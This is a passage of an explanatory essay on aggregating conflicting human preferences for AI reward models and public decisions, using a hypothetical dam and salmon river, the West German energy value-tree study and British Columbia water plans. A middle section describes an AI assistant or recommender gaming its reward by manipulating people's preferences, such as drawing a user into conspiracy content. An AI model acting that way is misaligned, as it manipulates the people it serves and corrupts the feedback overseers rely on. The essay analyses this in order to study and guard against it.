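At a weight of 0.49, power scores 69 and fish score 72. At 0.51 the scores are the other way round.

Both frontiers can describe the same river. Suppose electricity output and salmon numbers trade off at a constant rate. If scores rise in a straight line, the frontier is straight. If returns diminish so that each score is ten times the square root of the percentage of the maximum achieved, the frontier is exactly this quarter circle, and the change in weight moves electricity output from 48% of its maximum to 52%. A designer who assumes straight-line scores to save time may therefore build a controller whose behaviour depends on the second decimal of a weight, even though the stakeholders would have preferred a mixture at either weight.

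The authority's choice among four plans also changes suddenly, at weights of 0.12 and 0.50, but the analyst can calculate these points in advance. In an open search, people can find such points only by repeating training with different weights.

### Choosing with a set of weights

One response is to keep every set of weights that fits a person's answers and choose an option that does reasonably well under all of them. Maximising the average total over a probability distribution of weights picks the same option as using the average weights, because the total is a weighted sum. On the straight frontier, the policy therefore still flips when the average weight crosses 0.5.

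Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, consider a set of possible weights without assigning probabilities to them, and plan for the worst case in that set. They wanted to help officials in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The officials could choose between two policies but found it very hard to state all their preferences. In this method, they therefore compare pairs of policies, selected so that their answers will most improve the final recommendation.

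Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, explain how the set can allow for noise. If someone prefers policy $x$ to policy $y$ in question $k$, their weights $u$ have to satisfy only

$$u\cdot(x-y)\ge-\varepsilon_k,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_k$ may not exceed a fixed total. A single careless answer therefore doesn't rule out the person's real weights.

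They tested the method on 193 online workers and 25 policies for allocating intensive-care beds during the Covid pandemic. Each worker answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random. The program made a recommendation from each set of answers, and the worker compared the two. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the recommendation based on the method's questions and 61 chose the other. This supports the way the method picks questions, but it is little evidence for preparing for the worst case, because both recommendations did that.

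Two common definitions of the worst case can give different results. Suppose a power user's repeated answers put her weight on power between 0.45 and 0.60, with her weight on flood safety still at 0.30. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option under the same weights.

| Plan | Total at 0.45 | Total at 0.60 | Lowest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high dam | 57 | 72 | 57 | 4.5 |
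| B: no dam | 25 | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| C: lower dam, fish ladder | 61.5 | 63 | 61.5 | 9 |
| D: half-empty reservoir | 55.5 | 57 | 55.5 | 15 |

Plan C has the highest guaranteed total, but plan A has the smallest possible regret. Regret is the better guide here, because the guaranteed total depends on where the analyst puts zero. Suppose the analyst had scored power as a shortfall from the high dam, with 0 for A and −100 for B. People's preferences and the plans' regrets would stay the same, but the guaranteed total would be 12 for A and 3 for C, so A would win.

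Minimising the largest regret also makes the result change less abruptly on the straight frontier. When the weight on power ranges from 0.44 to 0.54, this method gives a power score of 40. Shifting the range to 0.46 to 0.56 raises the score to 60, whereas the same shift of 0.02 in a single weight could move the score from 0 to 100.

Regret is harder to use when nobody can list the options, because calculating it requires knowing the best option for every set of weights. Vayanos and colleagues have an exact method for regret only when the options can be listed. An AI developer could train policies for different weights and use those as the list, but the optimiser's curse would probably inflate the policies' scores and every regret measured against them.

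Adding an option can also change which plan is chosen, even when the new option isn't chosen itself. Suppose an engineer proposes a plan F that scores 42 for power, 75 for fish and 100 for flood safety. A's largest regret rises to 10.7 because F does well at a weight of 0.45. C's is still 9 and F's is 9.3, so C is now the choice. A search that keeps finding new policies may keep changing which one is chosen in this way.

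### Asking again and asking why

Using a set of weights makes it safer to be uncertain, but it doesn't explain why people's answers vary. If the cause is noise, repeating the questions helps. For example, if people give an answer they don't really hold 20% of the time, and these errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 10%. But repeating a misleading question in the same words doesn't make it less misleading. And if someone has learned something between rounds, taking the majority may discard a better new answer in favor of two old ones.

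An analyst can separate these causes by choosing how and when to repeat a question. Asking the same question twice in one session mostly shows noise. Rewording it shows the effect of the wording, and asking it again after people have seen new evidence or talked to each other shows what they have learned. Learning is the most likely explanation if the answers move in one direction, stay there a month later, and people stand by the new answer when the analyst shows them both answers.

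This plan should include discussion. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that theorists of deliberation object to polls in which people rank ready-made policies, because such polls ignore how people update their beliefs. These theorists prefer to bring stakeholders and experts together to discuss the trade-offs. That takes longer than a survey, but public decisions often include such meetings anyway.

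Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed, even with several sessions of data, and that researchers need to collect reasons. If an angler says "my neighbour's house flooded", the analyst can check that, but if she says "it just felt different today", the analyst has a good reason to average her answers. People can invent reasons afterwards, so a stated reason is evidence of learning but not proof.

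### When the system changes the weights it is scored on

A public authority can treat people's weights as independent of its plans, but a deployed AI system may itself change them. Suppose the authority has built the high dam and runs an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about the river and is trained on how satisfied they say they are. The anglers give the high dam 22 points and would give a river without a dam 60. But if the assistant persuaded them to adopt the power users' weights, they would give the existing dam 72. Persuading them would therefore raise their score by 50 points, compared with 38 for the best possible change to the river.

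*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem formally. In its model, the reward depends on the person's state of mind as well as on events, and the system's actions can change both. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would draw him in, and he would then rate each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will draw him in if it plans more than two steps ahead.

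They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that determine the reward | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Those the person started with | Can lock them in, or leave the person unhappy later |
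| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that, and may still reward harmful influence |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still lead people away from it |
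| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must prefer the system to inaction | May leave only inaction if they conflict |

Scoring by people's original preferences can serve them badly, even though it apparently gives the system no incentive to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original wish encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he is.

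These are formal arguments with deliberately simple examples, so they show what an objective rewards, but not how often real systems behave that way. A chatbot also has far more opportunity to change what people want than a gate controller has to change what anglers want, because it talks to people all day. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system which learns a user's values and vulnerabilities could gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions.

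This makes all the responses to unstable weights look weaker. If the authority fixes a set of weights before it deploys the assistant, the assistant gains nothing directly by persuading the anglers, but the set also won't reflect any change in the weights of the angler whose neighbour's house flooded. If the authority keeps updating the set from new answers, the assistant can again gain by persuading people. An assistant trained to minimise regret may also gain by making residents think alike, because regret is easier to keep low when the set is narrow.

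Repeating the questions doesn't reveal the assistant's influence, because anglers it has already swayed may give the same answer every time and appear to have stable preferences. For the same reason, Carroll and colleagues doubt that periodic retraining would be enough. Once a system has changed what someone wants, that person may ask for more of the same.

Asking people why their weights changed works better. If an angler says she worries less about salmon because the assistant told her they were recovering, somebody can check the fish count. This catches false claims, but an assistant could also persuade people by choosing which true facts to mention.

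*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences over a given period and in a single step. Such a limit would slow the damage and give people time to notice it. But it requires a baseline for how preferences would have changed anyway, which is difficult to find when one system serves everybody and there is no unaffected group for comparison. A simple cap also doesn't distinguish between changes caused by a good explanation of flood risk and changes caused by flattery.

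A public authority can accept people's latest considered answers because the plans it compares can't influence those answers. An AI system might score better by changing people's weights, so its developers should keep a set of weights fixed while it acts, prefer policies with low regret across that set, and revise the set only at scheduled reviews. If something the system told people changed their weights, reviewers should check whether it was true and what it left out before accepting the new weights.

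## Keeping each group's value model separate

People whose weights never change can still want opposite things. Suppose the only options are plan A, the high dam, and plan B, no dam. Power users score plan A at 72 and plan B at 10, while anglers score them at 22 and 60. If the authority averages the two groups' weights, plan A wins 47 to 35.

The averaged weights on power and fish are equal, and plan A's scores on the two are the reverse of plan B's, so power and fish cancel out. All 12 points of A's lead come from flood safety. Averaging therefore favors the dam for a reason that neither group puts first. If everyone in the valley scored the plans 47 to 35, the average would be the same, but nobody would object to the dam.

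Averaging also means deciding how much each group counts. If power users have a share $p$ of the influence, plan A scores $22+50p$ and plan B scores $60-50p$, so A scores higher whenever $p$ is above 0.38. Counting residents, households or electricity bills could give different shares, and someone who sees only the final totals can't tell which the authority used. Analysts who expect conflict therefore build one value model per group and show the authority all of them.

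### Nine organisations and West German energy

In 1979, when West Germany was divided over nuclear power, its parliament set up a commission that drew up four energy scenarios. Scenario 1 relied most heavily on nuclear power, scenario 2 relied on it less, and scenarios 3 and 4 used none after 2000. Scenario 4 went furthest in saving energy and using solar energy. The research ministry then asked a team at the Nuclear Research Centre in Jülich to look for an energy policy that could help resolve the conflict. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt, 1987) describes the first stage of the team's work, in which analysts drew up a value tree for each of nine organisations and then combined the trees.

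*Die Wertbaumanalyse* (1984), the full German account by Keeney, Renn and colleagues, lists the ten organisations the centre had written to: the federation of industry, the largest electricity company, a power-plant manufacturer, the trade union federation, the engineers' association, the Catholic and Lutheran churches, a nature protection league, a network of ecological research institutes and a federation of citizens' environmental groups. The analysts usually met one to three people from an organisation for one to three hours. They asked about general values, then about what made particular energy systems good or bad, and sent each organisation a draft tree to correct.

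Two of the environmental organisations did not take part as planned. The ecological institutes declined because they had already published their values in a book, so the analysts built a value tree from it and a supplementary one with a staff member. The citizens' federation, which claimed to represent the interests of about three million people, met the analysts but never gave them an interview. Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, says that this federation and the plant manufacturer were probably the most controversial organisations on the list. He still assumes that the joined tree covers every viewpoint in German society, which is hard to accept when the federation is missing from it.

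To join the trees, the analysts sorted 85 criteria under eight headings: financial and material costs, security of supply, the economy, the natural environment, health and safety, social effects, political effects and international effects. The finished tree had more than 100 items, and one decision maker who received the list protested that "too much is too much". Renn (1986), in *Decision Making in Energy Policies with Conflicting Interests*, reports that all the participating groups accepted the tree because none had to compromise at this stage; each could give zero weight to anything it didn't care about.

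The joined tree kept some disagreements visible. For example, some people wanted to protect nature for its own sake and others only because pollution makes people ill. A single criterion called "environment" would have hidden this difference, so the analysts listed damage to nature and damage to health separately.

The joined tree also lost other parts of the groups' values. The analysts left out humility and poverty, which the churches had included, because these values were hard to apply to everyone. They treated the nature league's wish for a decentralised economy as mostly a means to other items on the list. The Catholic bishop had distinguished "relative" risks, which benefits could offset, from "absolute" risks to humanity's existence, but the joined tree makes catastrophes one criterion under health and safety. If someone adds up weighted scores from that tree, enough cheap electricity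 can make up for a threat to humanity. Choosing his own weights doesn't help the bishop, because he wanted a limit on absolute risks whatever the benefits.

The tree also didn't settle how to weight the criteria. Renn saw no legitimate way to combine different groups' weights into one set for society, so the Jülich team turned to 24 panels of about 25 randomly chosen citizens. Each panel spent four days learning about the scenarios, scoring them and weighting the criteria. The average scores favoured scenario 3 so clearly that it would have come first under any participant's weights. But 43% of participants made scenario 2 their first choice, compared with 39% for scenario 3.

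Some participants doubted that scenario 3 could supply enough energy. Many thought that environmental benefits should not make up for bad scores on all the economic criteria, as they can in a weighted sum. Renn adds that people were reluctant to admit how much prosperity mattered to them, and that some voted with politicians they trusted. The calculation may have widened the gap too, because it combined each person's weights with the average of everyone's scores instead of that person's own scores.

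Even the first choices had no single winner. Scenario 2 was the most popular, but the two scenarios without nuclear power together got more first choices than the two with it. The panels' results went to the government as advice, and politicians kept the final choice.

### Finding out what people disagree about

Separate value models let an analyst identify what kind of disagreement the groups have. Keeney and colleagues distinguish disputes about missing criteria, facts and values. The analyst can add a missing criterion to the value tree, and evidence may settle a factual dispute, but a dispute about values needs negotiation or a vote.

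Suppose plan C, the lower dam with a fish ladder, is available again, but the groups no longer agree on its fish score of 60. Power users expect the ladder to work and score it 90. Anglers expect most salmon to miss the entrance and score it 30. If the analyst averages the scores and the weights separately, the fish score is still 60 and plan C still wins with 60.5 points. But with their own scores and weights, power users give C a total of 66 and anglers give it 40. The average of those totals is 53, which is less than the 54.5 for plan D, the half-empty reservoir. Averaging the inputs hides that the people who care most about fish are also the ones who expect the ladder to fail.

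Keeney and colleagues point out that an analyst can repeat the calculation with one group's values and another group's facts. For plan C this gives four totals:

| | If the ladder works | If the ladder fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power users' weights | 66 (A is best, with 72) | 60 (A is best, with 72) |
| Anglers' weights | 76 (C is best) | 40 (B is best, with 60) |

Whether the ladder works doesn't affect the power users' first choice, but it determines whether anglers want a dam at all. A trial of the ladder could therefore remove much of the conflict. If it works, the groups will still disagree about A and C because they assign different weights.

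Some factual disputes are much harder to settle. In 1984 nobody could know what oil would cost in 2010, and no government would cut off electricity to study the effect on jobs. The Jülich team asked specialists for ranges as well as single estimates and brought together 17 experts with opposing views for a two-day seminar.

Agreement can also be misleading. The West German organisations named similar general values but often meant different things by them. For example, they all cared about unemployment but differed on when people should count as unemployed. Someone who asked them only how much weight to give "employment" would have mistaken a disagreement about what it meant for one about how much it mattered.

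### What one reward model does with many people's choices

Developers who train one reward model on comparisons from many people combine those people's values, whether or not they mean to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the data, such as who the judge is or which standard the judge applies. They prove that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that judges see every pair equally often and that there is enough data.

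The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the number of wins that the reward model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had:

$$\sum_y \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}=\sum_y p(x,y).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for option $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share of judges who prefer $x$ to $y$, with $p(x,x)$ set at one half. The left side rises with $r(x)$, so an option with more wins must get a higher reward.

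Suppose the judges are 60 power users and 40 anglers, and they compare plans A and B with a third plan, G. Plan G dredges the river for boats, produces no power, prevents no floods and leaves half as many salmon as B. Power users give G 5 points and anglers give it 30, so everyone prefers B to G.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high dam | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
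| B: no dam | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| G: dredging | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, even though 60% of the judges prefer A and A's average total is higher, 52 to 30. It also predicts that about 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. If nobody had proposed dredging, the reward model would have ranked A first. For a chatbot, the options are whichever answers the developers happened to collect, so a batch of poor answers could change how the reward model ranks two good ones.

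The Borda count can still produce a sensible winner. With equal groups and the original four plans, plan C wins, as it does on average totals. But D comes last, despite averaging 54.5 against A's 47 and B's 35, because the comparisons record that most plans beat D but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the judges disagreed. They tested this on data in which some judges picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the unsafe answer higher on 25% of test prompts designed to get round safety training. Using the low end of the learned range as the score reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

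A wide range shows that people disagree but not why. One judge may reject an answer about a medicine because she believes the dose is wrong, and another because the answer is too long. The Jülich analysts could ask people for their reasons, but most comparison data contain only the choice.

### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Comparisons do contain indirect evidence about strength of preference, because people with a weak preference sometimes pick the other answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction training can lose when this is the only evidence. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

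$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

where $u$ is the person's value and a larger $\beta$ means that choices follow values more closely. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it actually achieves, in the worst case.

Suppose $\beta$ is 20. Sixty people value a short answer at 0.1 and a detailed one at 0, while forty value the detailed answer at 1 and the short one at 0. The sixty pick the short answer 88% of the time and the forty almost never do, so the short answer wins 53% of comparisons. A system trained to give the short answer achieves an average value of 0.06, while the detailed answer would achieve 0.40.

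For large $\beta$, no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mixture, reaches this limit. Ordinary training on a reward model can have a distortion of at least about $\beta$. When developers also restrict how far training moves a system from its starting behaviour, as they normally do, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no upper bound, depending on which pairs people compare.

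These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller. But the results show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem. Swing weighting elicits strength of preference directly, so within a group it provides information that comparisons mostly lack.

### Learning a separate reward for each group

If developers know which group each judge belongs to, they can train a reward model on each group's comparisons. If they don't, they can try to infer the groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this by alternating between assigning each judge to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to the judges assigned to it. It then trains the language model to do well for whichever group is worst off.

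The researchers report win rates more than 16% higher on average than with ordinary training, and more than 33% higher for minority groups, without a loss for the majority. This was an early demonstration with small language models, and the groups were easier to sort than real people are because the researchers had given them clearly different tastes.

A newer method lets the number of groups depend on how much people are willing to concede. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) represent each person by a set of weights and a table of which values are relevant to which options. Their program links people whose weights and tables are close enough, moves linked people towards each other, and breaks a link if they drift too far apart. People who end up connected share one value model.

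Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this method to 876 people who had taken part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Earlier researchers had estimated how much weight each person gave five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, from their choices and stated reasons. The number of groups depended heavily on the tolerance, which Hernández-Sánchez's team set from the distances between pairs of participants.

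| Tolerance for difference | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Upper quartile | 3 |
| Largest distance | 1 |

With eight groups instead of one, the average distance between members' weights fell from 0.25 to 0.08. The eight shared models also differed sharply, which a single average would have hidden. The option of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands ranked first of six in one group and last in another.

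Using more groups will almost always fit people better, since a group of one fits its member perfectly. At the lowest tolerance, the 45 groups included one large group and many with only one person. The better fit therefore can't show how many groups there really are. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer eight groups because they fit nearly as well as 45 and are easier to interpret, which is reasonable but still a judgement.

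Training separate reward models has another drawback, which this study did not measure. If developers split a set of comparisons among eight reward models, each is trained on fewer judgements. Reward models trained on less data are easier to over-optimise, so a small group could have its own reward model and still be served badly by it.

### Who decides what counts as a group

The choice of groups can decide the outcome. Suppose the authority counts each group equally and then splits the anglers into commercial and recreational groups, which have the same weights. Plan A's average falls from 47 to about 39 and plan B's rises from 35 to about 43, so the dam loses even though nobody has changed their mind. Counting people instead of groups prevents this, but it lets a large group outvote a small one that has far more at stake.

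If groups are built from organisations, their representatives can explain and correct a model. But this favours people who are already organised, and those who refuse to take part may hold the most distinctive views. To reach other people, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel held two forums with selected members of the West German public, combining focus groups with direct questions about values (*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*).

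An AI company can easily overlook people who never use its product. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet remain misaligned because it serves some people at others' expense. His example is crime-prediction software, which the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct. Sorting users' comparisons into groups can't reveal the values of people who made no comparisons.

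Members of a group also differ in their values. In the West German study, one bishop spoke for a church to which about 40% of the population belonged. The two managers from the plant manufacturer insisted that their company had no common value tree, because its staff held many different values. In a second test, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues treated each of 36 countries as one person, although each country's numbers came from surveys of its divided population. A group model can hide conflict among its members just as an average over everyone can, so analysts need to check how well it fits the people it is meant to represent.

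Scores from different groups also may not be comparable. The river table scores power users and anglers on the same scale from 0 to 100, but a point may not matter equally to both. If a point matters more than about 1.6 times as much to an angler as to a power user, perhaps because the angler's income depends on salmon, plan B has the higher average. The weights don't show how much a point matters to one group relative to the other, because each group compared only its own swings with one another.

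Reward models make the problem worse because their zero points are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model can therefore change which group appears worst off. Developers can set the zero at the score of a standard answer, but their choice of answer then affects which group's interests the training protects.

### What personalising solves

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by learning a separate reward for each user, so that one person can get short answers and another long ones. This also removes the need to divide users into groups for such preferences, although each user may provide very few judgements to learn from. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues similarly suggest different energy policies for areas where different groups predominate.

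Personalising can't help when the answer one person gets affects somebody else. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter to pressure a tenant into leaving. If the chatbot follows only the landlord's values, it ignores the tenant, who isn't using it. Similarly, an angler and an electricity customer could each have an assistant that explains the dam the way they prefer, but one controller still sets the dam's gates for both of them.

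AI developers can also keep a separate value model for each group, with some changes to the method. They can use the models to find out what people disagree about, as the analysts did for energy, but only if they record who made each comparison and ask at least some judges for their reasons. They also need to try several plausible ways of dividing people into groups and publish how the system's behaviour changes. Where one policy affects everyone, they still need a separate rule for choosing it, and they should state that rule openly instead of defaulting to however the reward model counts wins.

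## Looking for options every group can accept

Separate value models show where groups disagree and can help an analyst reduce the disagreement. Plan C, the lower dam with a fish ladder, is each group's second choice. It scores 9 points below the high dam for power users and 2 points below the undammed river for anglers. The engineers happened to propose C, but an analyst can use the groups' weights to see how it might be improved.

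### Trading what each group values least

A point of fish adds 0.6 to the anglers' total and 0.1 to the power users', and the reverse is true of power. So the analyst looks for changes that give one group a lot of what it values most while lowering the other group's total only slightly.

Suppose the operator of plan C releases extra water on spring nights, when young salmon are swimming to the sea and electricity is cheap. This lowers the power score by 4 points and raises the fish score by 15, so anglers gain 8.6 points overall and power users lose 0.9. A second change, generating more electricity in winter, raises the power score by 8 points and lowers the fish score by 3, so power users gain 4.5 points overall and anglers lose 1.0.

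Each group would block one of these changes if it were proposed alone, but both groups gain when the changes are combined. Plan H, which combines them, scores 66.6 for power users and 65.6 for anglers, compared with 63 and 58 for plan C. Power users still prefer the high dam, but by about 5 points instead of 9.

The engineers then have to forecast plan H from scratch instead of adding up the effects of the two changes, because the changes may affect each other. If the dam saves water for winter by holding it back in late summer, the river gets warmer and salmon eggs die.

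### Twenty-three dam plans in British Columbia

British Columbia used this kind of procedure to change how its dams release water. BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility, prepared 23 plans between 1999 and 2004, according to its *Water Use Plan FAQs*. Committees of residents, officials, environmental groups and First Nations agreed on objectives before helping to create options for operating the dams. *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 22 of the 23 plans ended in consensus.

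The Coquitlam plan was one of the hardest to agree on. The reservoir supplies a power station and much of Greater Vancouver's drinking water, and salmon need water in the river below it. In October 2001, after two years of meetings, members spent 12 hours on the flow options, and each option was blocked by more than one of them. They agreed instead to study the river and test different flows. In 2003 they unanimously accepted a plan called "Share the Pain", though some had reservations. It gave fish priority all year and set out what would happen in an extreme shortage, which reassured the drinking water authority. It cost BC Hydro $1–2 million a year in lost revenue.

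Committees could also recommend construction work, such as altering a spillway or improving a stream channel, which often cost much less than giving up electricity for the rest of a power station's life. On the Ash River, the agreed plan even increased power revenue, according to Water Power Magazine.

The record of 22 out of 23 needs some qualification. Water Power Magazine reported that the Duncan Dam committee's consensus was only "conditional". Mattison ruled on the plans, and one of his co-authors sat on the Coquitlam committee. The government also made agreement easier by compensating BC Hydro for lost electricity, up to a limit, and by leaving old grievances about the dams' construction to other negotiations. People with opposed values would probably agree less often if nobody paid for the concessions.

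On the Cheakamus River, none of 25 options won the agreement of the whole committee. The 16 remaining members split evenly, mostly over whether the fish measures gave enough weight to side channels that engineers had built as habitat. Half wanted higher flows and more monitoring, while the other half trusted the computer model and preferred lower flows. BC Hydro submitted a plan anyway, and the province's water comptroller held public hearings before deciding. He had the utility raise summer flows for rafting and review the plan after five years instead of 20.

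### Four rules for choosing a compromise

When talks end like this, somebody has to choose a plan, and stating the rule lets people see how the choice was made. The river authority could pick the plan with the highest average total across the groups. It could instead pick the plan whose lowest total from any group is highest, or the plan that keeps the largest regret of any group as small as possible. A group's regret is the difference between its total for the chosen plan and its total for its favourite.

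A fourth rule uses the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. It requires a fallback, meaning what will happen if the groups don't agree. If the fallback is worth $d_P$ to power users and $d_N$ to anglers, the authority picks the plan $a$ with the largest

$$(V_P(a)-d_P)\,(V_N(a)-d_N),$$

leaving out any plan that makes a group worse off than the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement the authority will build a stopgap scheme that both groups score at 30.

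| Plan | Average | Lowest total | Largest regret | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high dam | 47 | 22 | 38 | Anglers refuse |
| B: no dam | 35 | 10 | 62 | Power users refuse |
| C: lower dam, fish ladder | 60.5 | 58 | 9 | 924 |
| D: half-empty reservoir | 54.5 | 52 | 15 | 594 |

Plan C wins under all four rules, so the authority doesn't need to argue about which rule is right. But suppose a survey then finds that C's site is unstable, and the engineers offer four replacements.

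| Plan | Power users | Anglers | Average | Lowest total | Largest regret | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 85 | 40 | 62.5 | 40 | 20 | 550 |
| K | 75 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 675 |
| L | 68 | 50 | 59 | 50 | 17 | 760 |
| M | 58 | 54 | 56 | 54 | 27 | 672 |

Now each rule picks a different plan. J has the highest average because the power users' large gain outweighs the anglers' loss. M gives the worse-off group its highest score. K has the smallest maximum regret. Regret is measured from each group's favourite plan, which scores 85 for power users and 60 for anglers, so minimising the maximum regret leaves power users well ahead. L has the largest Nash product, which depends on proportional gains. Moving from M to L raises the power users' gain over the fallback by 36% and cuts the anglers' gain by only 17%.

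The first three rules also depend on a point meaning the same to both groups, which nobody has established. If the anglers' points were worth twice as much and the analyst doubled their totals, L would have the highest average and the smallest maximum regret. The minimum rule would switch from M to J, the worst of the four for anglers, because the doubled totals make anglers look well off. L would still have the highest Nash product, because doubling one group's scores doubles every product. Vamplew and colleagues say some researchers prefer the Nash product for AI systems for this reason.

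But the Nash product depends heavily on the fallback. If the authority will build the high dam when talks fail, L and M leave power users worse off than no agreement, and J beats K. If it will leave the river undammed, anglers refuse all four plans. So whoever sets the fallback has a lot of power over the result. In British Columbia, the fallback was a decision by an official, and neither side could be sure of winning.

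### Plans that fail when a forecast is wrong

All these totals rely on forecasts. *Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) studied four connected water utilities in North Carolina that supply well over a million customers and can transfer water to each other in a drought. A computer searched for combinations of supply measures on the efficient frontier under expected conditions. The researchers then changed their assumptions about water and the economy and checked how each utility would fare.

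Fairly small changes could make these supposedly optimal plans much worse, and could harm some utilities far more than others. Making one utility as secure as possible could also make its neighbours much less secure. Herman and colleagues next looked for the conditions in which failures clustered, and found that demand growth mattered more than any other uncertainty up to 2025. Slowing it from about 3% a year to 2.4% would make all the utilities considerably more secure and reduce the potential for conflict between them. A search that only rearranged the region's supplies would not have found this option.

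A follow-up by Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017), *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization*, argues that the cities need coordinated strategies that trigger action in time to prevent shortages. Such strategies are closer to a gate policy than to a dam plan because they specify what to do as conditions change.

The same kind of test changes the conclusion about plan C. If the fish ladder fails, anglers give C only 40 points, while D still gets 57 from power users and 52 from anglers. Suppose power users will accept anything above 55 and anglers anything above 50. With those thresholds, C is acceptable only if the ladder works, while D is acceptable either way. D is therefore more robust, even though C is the better compromise on the original forecast.

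### Searching every possible design

Engineers can also search every feasible design instead of starting from a list of plans, as Özer and Wolfert do. In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) explains how this search combines preferences. Each person or group has a preference curve for each measure of performance, and the computer takes a weighted sum of the curves. He objects to methods that stop at the efficient frontier, because people must still choose among the designs on it.

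Özer and Wolfert show that considering only designs on the frontier can exclude the best one. They constructed six small problems and filtered the designs by raw performance, trying every combination of "more is better" and "less is better". In three of the six, the filter removed the design with the highest combined preference.

For example, suppose salmon do best at a medium river flow. A filter may discard that flow whether it is set to prefer more water, which favours floods, or less, which favours a trickle. Özer and Wolfert also give an example where two people want opposite things from the same measure and their combined preference peaks in the middle.

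This is a good argument against filtering by raw performance, but it doesn't apply to filtering by the groups' totals. If one plan is better than another for some group and worse for none, its weighted average is also higher, as long as every group has some weight. So the plan with the highest average always passes that filter.

Wolfert's method also amounts to the highest-average rule, with weights for each group set in advance. In one of Özer and Wolfert's problems, swapping the two people's weights moves the best design to the opposite side of the frontier. The highest average can't guarantee acceptable outcomes by itself, though Wolfert claims that his method does guarantee them. Plan J has the highest average of the four plans in its set, and an angler could reasonably reject it. Acceptability has to come from limits that each group sets, and somebody has to check that at least one design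 meets them all.

### Training several policies and choosing later

AI developers who train a set of policies for different weights can postpone choosing a compromise. Vamplew and colleagues point out that developers can also switch policies without retraining if people's preferences change. Their paper describes an experimental system that watches a user's reaction, apologises if the user seems displeased, and switches to a policy that suits the user better. This works less well for a shared gate controller, because a policy that pleases one group may displease the other.

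The set of policies may not need to be large. On the quarter-circle frontier for power and fish, returns diminish and flooding stays the same. If the controller has only one policy, halfway along this frontier, a person whose weights are at an extreme loses 29 points compared with their ideal policy. With two well-placed policies, nobody loses more than 8 points, and with three, nobody loses more than about 3.

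More attributes make this much harder. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible combinations for two attributes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Most of the algorithms that Vamplew and colleagues reviewed in 2024 worked efficiently only for a few objectives, and most studies used two to four. For very large models, they describe a shortcut in which developers train one copy for each objective, then mix the copies' parameters in different proportions. This avoids training thousands of policies, but developers still have to test how each mixture behaves.

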